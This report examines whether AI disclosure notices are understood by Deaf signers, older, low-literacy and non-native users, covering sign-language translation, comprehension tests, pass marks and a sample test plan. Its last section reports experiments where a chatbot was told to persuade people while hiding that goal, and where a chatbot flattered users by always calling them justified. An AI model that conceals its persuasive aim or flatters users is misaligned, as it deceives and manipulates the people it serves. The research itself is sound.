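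The two groups did equally well on a test of visual puzzles, so the gap does not reflect a difference in reasoning ability. Deaf participants who signed better or read English better had higher health literacy. McKee and colleagues point to the shortage of health information in ASL.

In the test, people have to use a food label to make decisions, such as whether someone with an allergy can safely eat the food. Readers of "AI can make mistakes" similarly have to work out what the notice means for the answer in front of them. Deaf participants scored lower even though they took the test in ASL, so a signed translation of an AI notice probably won't be enough for everyone.

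But the test also requires arithmetic, which most AI notices don't, and it doesn't cover what people know about AI. So we can't use it to estimate what share of Deaf signers would understand "You are interacting with an AI system". Someone who struggles with percentages on a food label may still understand that sentence.

### Text in the order of signs

Another approach is to keep the text but arrange it in American Sign Language (ASL) order. *Enhancing the Accessibility and Comprehension of Online Informational Text* (Farayola and Loksa, 2025) gives the example "Yesterday I went to the doctor", which becomes "YESTERDAY, DOCTOR I GO".

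Researchers randomly assigned ten deaf adults in Baltimore to read a university's health pages in either ordinary English or ASL order. All ten were fluent in ASL and had limited English. Those who read the ASL version answered 81% of 20 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 29% for the English version. The lowest score in the ASL group was 65%, and the highest in the English group was 50%. Four of the five people in the ASL group then booked an appointment on the website, and nobody in the English group did.

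This difference is very large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But with five people in each group, a few unusually strong or weak readers could have exaggerated it. Farayola and Loksa also didn't test a plain English version, so some of the benefit may have come from shorter sentences rather than the order of the signs. All the participants lived in one city and had no more than a high school education. We can infer little from the result about Deaf signers who read English well, and nothing about people who don't sign, who would find the ASL version odd.

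Print also loses some of the grammar of sign languages. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, that many sign languages mark a yes/no question by raising the eyebrows, and that a headshake can express "not" without a separate hand sign. A writer who wrote down only the hand signs for "This is not a person" could end up with "THIS PERSON". That error would be critical in an interaction notice, so the writer has to put the "not" back into the text.

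### Signed consent forms

Consent forms in sign language are the closest thing to signed AI notices that researchers have tried out with users. In *Accessible Informed Consent Process in Interactive ASL Apps*, Benjamin, Tolossa and colleagues (2024) built a tablet app that explains a research study in ASL videos. Users reply by signing to the camera and agree to take part by signing "CONSENT".

The researchers tested the app with 34 deaf and hard-of-hearing signers at two conferences, one of them for Deaf seniors. It scored 71.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, about average for such systems. The questionnaire measures how easy people find an app to use, so the score doesn't show whether they understood what they were consenting to.

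The researchers also had to explain the app's own use of AI. They told participants to think of the AI as being in its "language-learning infancy", and report that this eased concerns and encouraged people to sign clearly. This was in effect an in-person notice about the AI's limits. The result is encouraging because people apparently changed what they did, although the researchers did not measure the effect. The comparison with a small child could also suggest that the app was learning from each person's signing, and a data-use notice would have to make clear whether it was.

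Some of the same researchers then made a bilingual version, described in *Joint Bilingual Navigation of Informed Consent and Intake Forms* (Seita, Usha and colleagues, 2025). It showed an English transcript next to the ASL video and highlighted each sentence as the signer reached it. People could use either language, check one against the other, and slow the video down. The 44 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who tried it at community events gave it a usability score of 71, while 23 hearing health professionals gave it 91. A company that tested a signed notice only on its own hearing staff could therefore overestimate its usability.

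The software recognized the sign "YES" 84% of the time but "CONSENT" only 57% of the time, often because people kept their hands near their faces while watching. Participants also wanted it to ignore unintentional movements. A button would be safer for a data-use notice, because a company should not treat an accidental gesture as permission to train AI on someone's messages. A button also works without a camera.

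A hearing viewer can glance at a label while listening to a presenter, but a Deaf viewer who looks from a signer to something else on the screen misses what the signer is saying. A signed notice should therefore come before the conversation or video, with the player paused until the notice ends.

### Are there signs for "AI", "model" and "training data"?

A translator can sign a notice clearly only if viewers know the signs. Young and colleagues discussed the vocabulary of medical trials with 19 Deaf users of British Sign Language (BSL), in groups led by native signers, and found no settled signs for ideas such as "randomization". Languages develop such vocabulary when their users encounter a topic, and few Deaf people had been invited to join a trial.

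A temporary sign can mislead because of how it looks. The usual BSL sign for "experiment" shows someone pouring test tubes, which is wrong for a trial of a talking therapy. When signers showed randomization by placing people in two locations, one group asked whether there could ever be more than two. Participants also thought the usual signs for "consent", which imply agreement or approval, were less accurate than one implying permission.

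The study predates today's chatbots and did not cover AI. Signers can spell out A-I with their fingers, as many Americans do, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the letters stand for. Some signers use newer signs for "artificial intelligence", but a Deaf pensioner may not know a sign that is common among Deaf software engineers. Young and colleagues similarly argue that a text signed in BSL isn't accessible if it uses the language of a Deaf academic elite.

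"Model" and "training data" are probably harder. In ASL, the everyday sign for "train" also means "practice", so a literal translation of "We use your chats to train our models" could suggest that employees practice on people's chats. "Model" is as easy to misread in ASL as in English. Translators would do better to translate the idea than the words, starting from a plain version like the one for people with low literacy.

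Translating a notice into sign language can also force a company to be more precise. In BSL, the direction of a verb's movement can show who does something to whom, and signers expect this detail. "Your data may be shared" leaves out who shares the data and who receives it. A signer translating it would naturally want to show where the data goes, and would have to ask the company.

Young and colleagues' participants often wanted an explanation to rule out likely misunderstandings, such as confusing a clinical trial with simply trying something. An interaction notice could do the same by stating that no person is writing the replies.

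*Adapting health education material for deaf audiences* describes a method that companies could borrow for AI notices. Its team lists the points that viewers need to learn, writes a script around them, adds background that many Deaf people have missed, and films Deaf actors. The team then translates the signing back into English for subtitles. Users rated the results as more relevant and effective, but the evidence is limited to these self-ratings. A notice made this way would be longer than a line of text, but a company would only have to film it once for each sign language and update it when the facts change.

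### Signing avatars and AI translation

Avatars, which are animated or lifelike digital figures, can sign text automatically. This would be cheaper than filming a new video for every message, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of deaf and hearing researchers, report that current systems can't translate in real time at high quality. The largest collection of sign language video they list has 3,207 hours, far less than the material available for text and speech. Much of the large-scale data shows interpreters on television rather than Deaf people signing to each other, so avatars may learn signing that follows the spoken language too closely.

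There is also no agreed way to measure whether people understand generated signing. Some researchers rely on automated back-translation, which can give high scores to signing that a machine can read but a Deaf person finds unnatural. It also can't assess facial expressions. An avatar that left out the headshake for "not" would make the same mistake as the written "THIS PERSON".

*Cripping AI* (2026) describes strong opposition from deaf communities to sign language technology that left out facial expressions. Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) collected the views of deaf and hard-of-hearing people in several countries for *Nothing about us without us*. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues cite this study among research calling for deaf people to have real decision-making roles in such projects, not just to comment at the end.

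The World Federation of the Deaf and the British Deaf Association have published guidance on AI. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues draw on such guidance to argue that AI should provide access when no interpreter is available, but not quietly replace interpreters. They accept it for low-risk uses such as transport announcements, if deaf experts check the quality, but never as an adequate replacement in medical consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings. They also warn that some deaf people could get human interpreters while others get cheaper tools.

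A standard AI notice could count as a low-risk use of signing avatars, because it is short and an expert can check it in advance. But a company hardly needs an avatar for such a short notice, since a Deaf presenter could record it in an afternoon. Avatars would be more useful for notices that change often, though each new version would still need checking.

A signing avatar may also need its own AI notice. The Commission's definition of a deepfake covers realistic AI-generated human avatars that could falsely appear authentic. A business that publishes a video with a lifelike AI signer would therefore probably have to label it, but not if the signer is an obvious cartoon. A tool that only turns live speech into signing probably doesn't need an interaction notice, because the Commission treats translation tools like the transcription tools that doctors use.

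Even where a label is required, "AI" in the corner of the video may not be enough. Viewers could think it refers to the film when it refers to the signer, or the reverse. They also need to know that the translation might be wrong, which "AI" alone doesn't make clear. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues recommend explaining the known limits of these tools in signed video as well as text. For a clinic, a Deaf presenter could introduce the avatar by signing, "A computer made this signer. It can make mistakes. You can ask for a human interpreter."

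## How can comprehension be measured?

A clinic that films a Deaf presenter introducing its signing avatar still has to find out what patients think the message means. It could ask them whether the video was clear, quiz them about it, or watch what they do next. These methods can give very different results for the same notice.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | Whether words and sentences are long | Whether anyone understood them |
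| Self-rating | Which of two versions feels easier | Confident mistakes |
| Multiple-choice question | Whether people recognize the right answer | Lucky guesses, and mistakes that are not among the options |
| Open question | Whether people can supply a fact without seeing options | Knowledge that people find hard to express |
| Explaining the notice back | What people think the whole message means | Gaps that people hide by repeating its words |
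| Task that depends on the notice | Whether people can act on it | Why they failed |
| Eye tracking | Whether people looked at it | What they made of it |

No published study appears to have compared these measures on AI notices. The comparisons below used health texts, news articles and simplified documents, so any conclusions about AI notices are inferences.

### What readability formulas count

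Flesch-Kincaid, one of the most widely used readability formulas, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text. It multiplies the average number of words per sentence by 0.39 and the average number of syllables per word by 11.8, adds the two results and subtracts 15.59. It gives some odd results for short AI notices.

| Notice | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
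|---|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | 4 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| "We may use your chats to train our models" | 9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| "We do not use your chats to train our models" | 10 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." | 5.5 | 2.2 | 12.3 |

The formula rates the sentence about training as suitable for first graders, because it counts syllables and does not account for the unfamiliar meanings of "train" and "models". A notice with the opposite meaning gets almost the same score. Scores for such short texts are also unstable. Changing "make mistakes" to "be inaccurate" in the first notice would raise its grade from 3.7 to 9.6.

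In *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension to Evaluate Readability Formula*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025) tested whether readability formulas predict how well people understand longer texts. They gave 487 people health information to read or listen to, from sources as different as Simple Wikipedia and the medical journal BMJ. After each text, participants rated its difficulty, answered two multiple-choice and two true-or-false questions, and typed everything they could remember.

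The researchers correlated the results with four formulas. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Among people who read the texts, the correlations between the formulas and correct answers ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, which is effectively zero. The correlations with rated difficulty were between 0.20 and 0.33 in size. The formulas therefore roughly predicted how hard a text felt, but did not predict how many questions people would get right.

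The study has weaknesses that could hide a real relationship. Each text had its own questions, which ChatGPT wrote and a doctor checked. Readers got 76% right for the BMJ's technical articles and 72% for its lay summaries, so the questions about the harder texts may have been easier. Four questions are a crude test, especially when a reader who guessed would have a 50% chance of getting each of two of them right. One formula, SMOG, predicted how much people remembered, with a correlation of −0.34, although the paper's abstract reports no link between formulas and memory. Most participants had a bachelor's degree, and long words may matter more to people with low literacy. The results give good reason not to accept a formula's score as proof of comprehension, but they don't show that long words are harmless.

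Experts may not be much of an independent check on a readability formula. *LC-Score* (Tardy, Roze and Poupet, 2023) compared three formulas with people's judgments of French texts. The formulas agreed closely with four specialists in clear language, with absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, but only weakly with 26 online workers, at 0.13 to 0.20. The specialists had an easier task, because half of their texts were simplified versions with sentences less than half as long as the originals. A company that checks its score with a plain-language consultant may mainly learn that its sentences are short.

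Readability formulas are useful for sorting. An insurer with 300 documents can use one to find the worst in minutes, then spend its testing budget on those.

### Ratings and quizzes

*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) compared four measures: quiz answers, difficulty ratings, the time people took to answer, and reading speed. The study recruited 18 young adults with intellectual disabilities in Austria and 18 people without, mostly current or former students. Everyone read 12 German texts on a tablet, some original, some simplified by professionals, and some simplified by software. A good measure should at least show a difference between the originals and the professionals' versions.

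Among participants with intellectual disabilities, quiz answers detected this difference best and difficulty ratings worst. These participants rated the software's texts as slightly easier than the originals, although their answers improved only modestly. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that people who lose interest in a text may rate it more or less at random.

Reading speed was also misleading. The participants with intellectual disabilities read faster than the others (an average of 203 words per minute, compared with 168) because some of them skimmed or skipped texts. A company that took fast reading as a sign of a clear notice could therefore choose one that people gave up on.

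The participants without disabilities answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, and all of them got the same 25 of the 48 questions right. Questions this easy cannot show which version of a text is better. A company that tests its quiz on its own staff might conclude that all its drafts are equally clear.

The participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, but some of those answers were guesses. If everyone who doesn't know the answer to a four-option question picks at random, about a quarter of them will get it right. So if 60 people in 100 know the answer, about 10 of the other 40 will guess it, and the score will be about 70%. The share who knew the answer is therefore roughly the score minus 25 percentage points, divided by 0.75. By that formula, the participants with intellectual disabilities knew about 30% of the answers.

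Guesses are rarely random. People can rule out an implausible option, which makes them more likely to guess correctly, and a tempting wrong answer can push scores below chance. Offering "I don't know" reduces guessing, but cautious people may choose it even when they are fairly sure of the answer.

A study of deaf readers seems to contradict the Austrian one. Alonzo, Dingman and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Complexity of Simplified Texts*, analyzed results from 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults who read science news written at about a 12th-, 9th- or 4th-grade level. The best measure was agreement with the statement "This text was easy to read", the only one that distinguished easy from hard articles among both stronger and weaker readers.

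Quiz answers worked as a measure of comprehension only when the participants were weaker readers, the texts were about eight grade levels apart, and the questions were simple. For example, one simple question was "What is true about the animal?", and its harder version asked about "the animal's physical composition". With the harder wording, the quiz partly tested whether people understood the question.

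The results likely differ in part because of the order of the steps. The deaf participants rated each article after taking the quiz, so they had just found out how much they had understood, while the Austrian participants gave their ratings before seeing any questions. The deaf participants were also reading texts that human editors had simplified well. When Alonzo and colleagues (2022) later used texts that differed in fluency, ratings of how easy a text was to read or understand worked only among stronger readers.

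Ratings can therefore help a company choose between two drafts, but only answers or actions can show whether a notice meets a pass mark.

### Answers in people's own words

Multiple-choice questions can only detect mistakes that their author thought of. If asked who was writing, someone who thought the notice in Thongbue Wongbandue's chat meant that a real woman was writing with AI could reasonably choose either "a person" or "a computer".

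An open question such as "Who is writing these messages?" allows unexpected answers, but it still hints that authorship matters. Asking people to explain the notice in their own words gives fewer hints. Doctors and nurses call this method "teach-back" and use it to check that they have explained a treatment clearly. An interviewer might say, "Imagine that a friend sees this message and asks you what it means. What would you tell them?" This wording presents the exercise as a test of the notice rather than the participant, which matters to people who have bad memories of school tests.

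When participants repeat the notice word for word, the interviewer has to ask what "generated" means here, or what the friend should do differently after reading the message. Before the interviews, researchers should write down which points a correct explanation must include and which misunderstandings count as critical confusions. Two people should then score each answer separately, without knowing which version of the notice the participant saw.

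The main weakness of this method is that it also tests how well people can express themselves. A nurse from the Philippines who is learning German may understand a German notice perfectly but explain it badly in German. Participants should therefore be able to answer in whichever language they prefer. Interviews also take much longer than an online quiz, so samples are usually smaller.

### Tasks and eye movements

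Some researchers ask people to use the information instead of explaining it. Tong (2021), in *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats*, asked people to plan when they would take a medicine, using only its label. After 40 people had each tried three labels, the researchers revised the designs and tested the new ones on another 20. Someone who can read out "every eight hours" might still plan all three doses between breakfast and dinner, a mistake that a quiz about the wording would miss.

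To test a data-use notice, a researcher could ask participants to stop the company from training its AI on their chats. To test a notice about the AI's limits, the researcher could show participants a chatbot's answer about a museum's opening hours and ask what they would do before traveling there. The study also needs participants who see the same answer without the notice, because some people would check anyway. If 60% of people with the notice would check the museum's website, and 50% without it would, the notice raised the share by only 10 percentage points.

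A person can understand a notice and still fail a task based on it, for example by getting lost in the settings menu when trying to opt out. Combining the task with a comprehension question helps the company tell whether to fix the notice or the menu.

Eye tracking uses a camera to follow a person's gaze. It can show that someone never looked at the notice under the chat. A quiz can't show this reliably once the interviewer has drawn attention to the notice. But a long look can mean interest, slow reading or confusion. Glasses and drooping eyelids can also interfere with the camera, so a laboratory may lose more data from older participants than from students.

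### Asking questions in sign language

A written quiz measures a Deaf signer's command of English (or German, or French) as well as their understanding of the notice. Alonzo and colleagues asked their questions in English and noted that future studies could use American Sign Language (ASL). McKee and colleagues' health literacy test in ASL shows that researchers can measure understanding in sign language.

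*Conducting HCI Research with the Deaf Community in American Sign Language* (Mahajan, Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports lessons from five studies by a team of Deaf and hearing researchers. The team discussed the purpose of each question before translating it, then filmed the questions or had a signing researcher ask them live. English and ASL differ in how vague a question can be, and a translator who adds a specific example may give away the answer. The team included a reminder of this risk in the interviewer's script.

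Signing researchers interviewed the participants directly, and interpreters worked mainly for the hearing members of the team. This matters when participants are asked to explain a notice back, because an interpreter could unintentionally make a confused answer sound clearer.

Participants cannot sign while they are using their hands on a screen, so Mahajan and colleagues asked them to comment when they first saw a screen, between actions and after each task. In an eye-tracking study, the researchers gave all instructions beforehand and then moved out of view to keep participants' eyes on the screen.

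Interpreters voiced the recorded answers in English, software transcribed them, and a researcher who signs corrected the transcripts. The transcripts still lacked some of the participants' expression, so the signing researchers worked from the videos. In a comprehension test, someone who signs should likewise score the video, because a transcript could easily omit a headshake that reverses the meaning of an answer.

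Multiple-choice questions are awkward in sign language because each option is a video, and people have to remember all of them. Santacreu's undergraduate project with Deaf education experts, *Developing and Studying Novel Sign Language Technology*, added icons next to the videos so that people could recall each option without replaying it. On the experts' advice, the project also arranged rating scales from left to right. Early versions loaded too slowly to be usable, and the questionnaire did not work on phones. For a short AI notice, a live interview with open questions is probably simpler.

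### Pass marks in other fields

Companies that sell medicines in the EU have to test their leaflets on people, because EU law requires a leaflet to reflect consultations with "target patient groups" so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. *User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, explains that a test checks whether people can find information, understand it and act on it. Interviews usually last 30 to 45 minutes and include 12 to 15 questions, such as "Is this medicine safe to be taken by a pregnant woman?", according to Diapharm's *The practical application of readability user tests*.

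The pass mark for package leaflets comes from a 2009 European Commission guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), also publishes. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet*, from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, explains that at least 90% of literate adults must be able to find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That makes 81%, or at least 16 people out of 20. Romania's National Medicines Agency sets the same mark in *Decision No. 6* (2010). Under the Commission's guideline, a leaflet must reach the mark on every question, so good answers about the dose cannot make up for bad ones about pregnancy.

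The words "literate adults" are a serious limitation. The guideline recommends including people who find written information difficult, but it does not require a leaflet to reach the pass mark among them separately. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the Commission concluded after more than a decade of compulsory testing that the language of leaflets was often still too complex and that older people and those with low literacy were at a particular disadvantage.

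The US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance on non-prescription medicines recommends that label comprehension studies include people with low literacy. Companies choose a target for each message in advance, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could cause, rather than using a single pass mark. A similar approach to AI notices would set a higher target for "This is not a person" than for "We keep your chats for 30 days".

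The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned the forms that explain mortgages to borrowers. It tried out drafts in interviews, some in Spanish, and then tested the final forms on 858 people in 2013. People who used the new forms gave about 29% more correct answers than people who used the old ones. This is good evidence that the new forms improved understanding, but it doesn't show how well people understood them, because a 29% increase could take a score from 50% to about 65%, or from 70% to about 90%.

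The most useful rule for AI notices comes from safety symbol testing. The US standard, ANSI Z535.3, requires at least 85% of people to understand a symbol correctly, with no more than 5% critical confusions, in a test of at least 50 people. In one well-known critical confusion, some people thought a picture of a pregnant woman with a line through it meant the medicine prevented pregnancy, when it was a warning that the medicine could cause birth defects.

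| Field | Participants | Pass mark | Limit on critical confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicine leaflets | Usually 20 people | 16 of 20 find and understand each point | None |
| US over-the-counter labels | Include people with low literacy | The company sets a target for each message in advance | None, but riskier messages need higher targets |
| US mortgage forms | 858 people in the final study | None, but new forms had to outperform old ones | None |
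| US safety symbols | At least 50 people | 85% | 5% |

The European Commission's user tests of its AI icons had no published pass mark.

### What a pass mark can hide

Suppose a company tests a notice on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have low literacy. If 90% of the other 800 understand it and 55% of those with low literacy do, the overall score is 83% (720 + 110 = 830 people). The notice would pass an 80% threshold although almost half of the people with low literacy did not understand it. If none of the 200 had understood it, the overall score would still have been 72%.

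A test on a small panel can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose that 70% of all users understand a notice, and the company tests it on 20 of them with the EU's pass mark of 16. This poor notice will still pass about 24% of the time, because some panels will happen to include more people who understand it. A company that keeps recruiting new panels will probably get a pass within three attempts. A notice that 90% of users understand will pass about 96% of the time, so the rule is much better at passing good notices than at stopping poor ones.

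A random sample may also miss a small group altogether. If 2% of users belong to the group, a random sample of 20 has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of including none of them. Deaf signers make up roughly one in 700 people in the United States, so a random panel of 20 would include none of them about 97% of the time. A company has to recruit these participants deliberately.

### A test plan for one chatbot notice

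Suppose a bank wants to put this notice above its chatbot: "You are writing to a computer program, not a person. It can give wrong answers, even when it sounds sure. Check important answers with our staff. We use what you write to teach the program. To stop this, press 'Do not use my messages'."

The bank recruits five panels of 50 people: adults over 65, people with low literacy, non-native readers, Deaf signers and other customers. Adult education classes, community groups and Deaf organizations are better places to recruit than online research platforms. A short reading test identifies low literacy better than asking about schooling. The non-native readers should have several first languages, because false friends differ between languages. Someone who belongs to two groups, such as an older immigrant, counts in both, and the bank recruits until each panel has 50.

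Each session starts with an ordinary task, such as asking the chatbot how to replace a lost card. The notice appears as it would in real use. The interviewer then asks whether the participant saw any message about the chatbot. This shows how many people notice it before the interview draws attention to it.

Next, the interviewer shows the notice again, leaves it on screen and asks the participant to explain it to an imaginary friend. The interviewer then asks three questions.

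| Topic | Question | Correct answer | Critical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | "Who or what is writing the answers?" | A computer, with no person writing | A member of the bank's staff |
| Limits | "The program says you can cancel your loan for free. What would you do next?" | Ask the staff or check the contract | Cancel it straight away |
| Data use | "What can the bank do with what you write, and what can you do about it?" | Teach the program with it, unless I press the button | The bank promises not to use it |

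Many people would check a loan contract anyway, so the interviewer also asks, "What makes you say that?" An answer that refers to the notice is better evidence of comprehension than one based on a bad experience with a chatbot. A signing interviewer questions deaf signers. If the bank has no signed version of the notice, deaf signers are shown the written one, because that is what they will see in the app.

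The notice passes if, in every panel of 50 people, at least 40 answer each question correctly and no more than two show a critical confusion. If 70% of a group could answer a question correctly, the notice would pass that question about 8% of the time, compared with 24% for a panel of 20 with the same 80% mark. If one person in ten in a group had a critical confusion, the panel would exceed the limit of two about 89% of the time.

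Larger panels also make a good notice less likely to fail by chance. Asking three questions in each of five panels gives 15 checks. If 90% of every group understood every point, and the results were independent, panels of 50 would reach 80% on all 15 checks about 87% of the time, and panels of 20 only about half the time.

To measure memory, the interviewer calls each participant by phone or video a week later and asks the same questions without showing the notice. If 45 people in a panel answered correctly on the day but only 25 a week later, the bank should keep the notice visible or repeat it. People probably forget more than this test shows, because the interview made participants think about the notice more than they would at home.

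If the bank also plays the notice on its phone line, the spoken version needs its own test. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, people who listened to patient instructions answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for those who read them.

The costs below are U.S. estimates. The $40 payment is what Alonzo and colleagues paid for a 70-minute session, and the other figures are assumptions.

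| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for the main session | 250 people × $40 | $10,000 |
| Payments for the retest | 250 people × $10 | $2,500 |
| Interviews and scoring | 250 people × 2 hours × $50 | $25,000 |
| Recruitment | 250 people × $30 | $7,500 |
| Filming, translation and interpreting | Fixed amount | $10,000 |
| Total | | $55,000 |

A second round after a rewrite would cost almost as much again.

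### Cost, small panels and changing notices

A large bank can afford $55,000, but a charity with a free chatbot can't. Five panels of 20 would bring the cost down to about $28,000, which is still too much for many organizations. Most interaction notices have to convey the same fact, so a regulator or trade association could instead test a few versions in several languages and publish the results. A charity that used a tested notice, in a similar place on the screen, would then need only a handful of interviews to check for problems. Data-use notices are harder to share because companies use people's data in different ways.

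A panel of 50 people is too small to estimate the exact share of older adults or non-native readers who understand a notice. Even if all 50 answered correctly, several percent of the group could still get it wrong. But small panels are good at finding common problems. If one person in ten misreads a notice, a panel of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one person who does. This is why medicine companies test in stages. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* describes a first round, usually with ten people, followed by revisions and a second round to verify the new version. A company could use ten people from each group to improve its draft and keep the panels of 50 for the final version.

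Most updates to a chatbot don't change what its notice has to convey. This weakens the hardest objection to careful testing, which is that a test takes months while AI products change every few weeks. After a model is replaced, for example, the notice still has to convey that the chatbot is a computer program that can be wrong. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a notice doesn't require new interviews either, but a new feature that publishes chats or sends them to another company does.

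Medicine regulators have a similar problem, with thousands of leaflets, many of them alike. They allow "bridging", in which a company relies on the test of a sufficiently similar leaflet and explains why the result applies to its own. Bridging can be abused through a series of small changes, until the latest version has little in common with the one people tested. In a presentation on the shortcomings of EU leaflets, Dorazil listed a study's recommendations, including repeated user testing of changes. A company could retest only the sentence it has changed, with ten people from each group, and repeat the full test once a year.

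## Is understanding a notice enough to protect people, and what are the alternatives?

People can understand a notice and still be as easy to influence as before. Several experiments published in 2026 measured this with written arguments, chatbots and deepfake videos. They provide direct evidence about adults who take online surveys, but their implications for deaf, older, low-literacy and non-native users are mostly inferred.

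### Knowing it is AI and being influenced anyway

In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, participants read arguments about four policies on which few people have firm views, such as importing prescription drugs, and rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label. The true difference is unlikely to be more than about two points either way.

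Without a label, only 31% of participants thought that AI had written the argument, so the label gave many people new information. The argument was just as persuasive with the label. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the arguments were accurate, and someone persuaded by an accurate argument isn't harmed, whoever wrote it. The label also described the AI as an "expert", which may have offset any distrust.

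A chatbot that hides its purpose is more worrying. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot was told to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that goal.

| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
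| An AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal | 6.3 points |

The plain AI label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in the study knew they had been talking to AI, whether or not they saw the label. The result therefore shows little about people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, as some older users do.

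Telling people about the chatbot's goal halved its influence, which is the best evidence that a better notice can protect people. But the notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, so it was much longer than a label. People with low literacy might gain less from it, though a sentence such as "This program is trying to change your mind" might help. Such notices also depend on companies being honest when they write them.

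Flattery can do harm even when every fact is right. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always treated their behavior as justified. One group saw no notice, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no notice, in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary between people. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.

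| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning that it may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The basic notice changed none of the measured perceptions of the chatbot. The stronger warnings made people trust it less and see it as less objective, but no banner had a significant effect on the outcomes in the last two columns. The warnings might still have had a small benefit, because the margins of error for people's belief that they were right extend to about −0.2. The British study by Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a labeled news article.

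Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings address people's reasoning, while a chatbot's flattery works through their feelings. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. About 60% of participants were aged 25 to 44, and all had to hold a written conversation in English, so the study can't show whether an isolated 80-year-old would be more attached to a flattering chatbot, or whether someone with low literacy would read the longer banners.

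Warnings work better against deepfakes, though they don't remove the whole effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, Americans watched a fictional official appear to admit taking a bribe, then rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. The warning therefore removed about 60% of the video's effect. Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video.

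The official was fictional, so some participants may have assumed that the character was meant to be guilty. Falsely warning participants that a genuine video was a deepfake also lowered their belief in it, from 2.18 to 1.29.

In a follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfake witness with an Indian accent raised guilt ratings more than one with a British accent. The researchers suggest people may detect fakes better in a familiar accent. If so, people who live in a second language could find fakes harder to detect in many videos, but the study didn't test this group.

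### Better notices

One response is to design notices that let people experience the information instead of reading it. Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, calls this "visceral" notice. For example, lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed making phone cameras play a shutter sound, so people know when someone is photographing them. Regulators also considered artificial engine noise for quiet electric cars. The Jitterbug, a cell phone for older people, had a dial tone it didn't technically need, because its users knew from landlines that a dial tone meant they could make a call.

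Calo argues that repeated experiences may lose their effect more slowly than repeated messages, and that regulators should test notices based on experience before giving up on notices altogether. Calo also recommends showing people what a company has done with their own data. For example, a chatbot could display "Our staff read these two of your messages last month" instead of a policy stating that employees may review chats.

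Visceral notices don't suit everyone. A dial tone helps someone who grew up with landlines, but a teenager may not recognize it and many deaf people can't hear it. Chatbots have no older version whose cues a designer could borrow, and companies often give them names, photos and friendly voices that suggest a person. According to research that Calo cites, people react to humanlike designs as if someone were there, even when they know no one is. Removing the photo and the name might therefore work better than adding a label, but no published study seems to have tested this with any of the four groups.

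Disability rights provide a different reason to keep notices that doesn't depend on their effects. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires member countries to provide public information in accessible formats, in good time and at no extra cost, and to accept and facilitate the use of sign languages. On this view, a company that tells hearing customers they are talking to AI owes Deaf signers the same information, whether or not they make good use of it, because hearing customers get it on the same terms.

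Equal treatment is a strong argument against dropping the signed version of a notice just because an experiment found that labels don't reduce persuasion. But a company could treat everyone equally by giving them all the same useless notice. The Convention covers disabled people, so it gives less support to non-native readers and to people who read poorly because they had little schooling.

There is also a practical argument for keeping notices. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* points out that people need more information as technology becomes harder to understand, and that US politics made stronger privacy laws unlikely. Giving up notices could leave people with no protection. This argument is weaker for chatbots now that states have begun to regulate what chatbots do.

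### Rules that don't depend on reading

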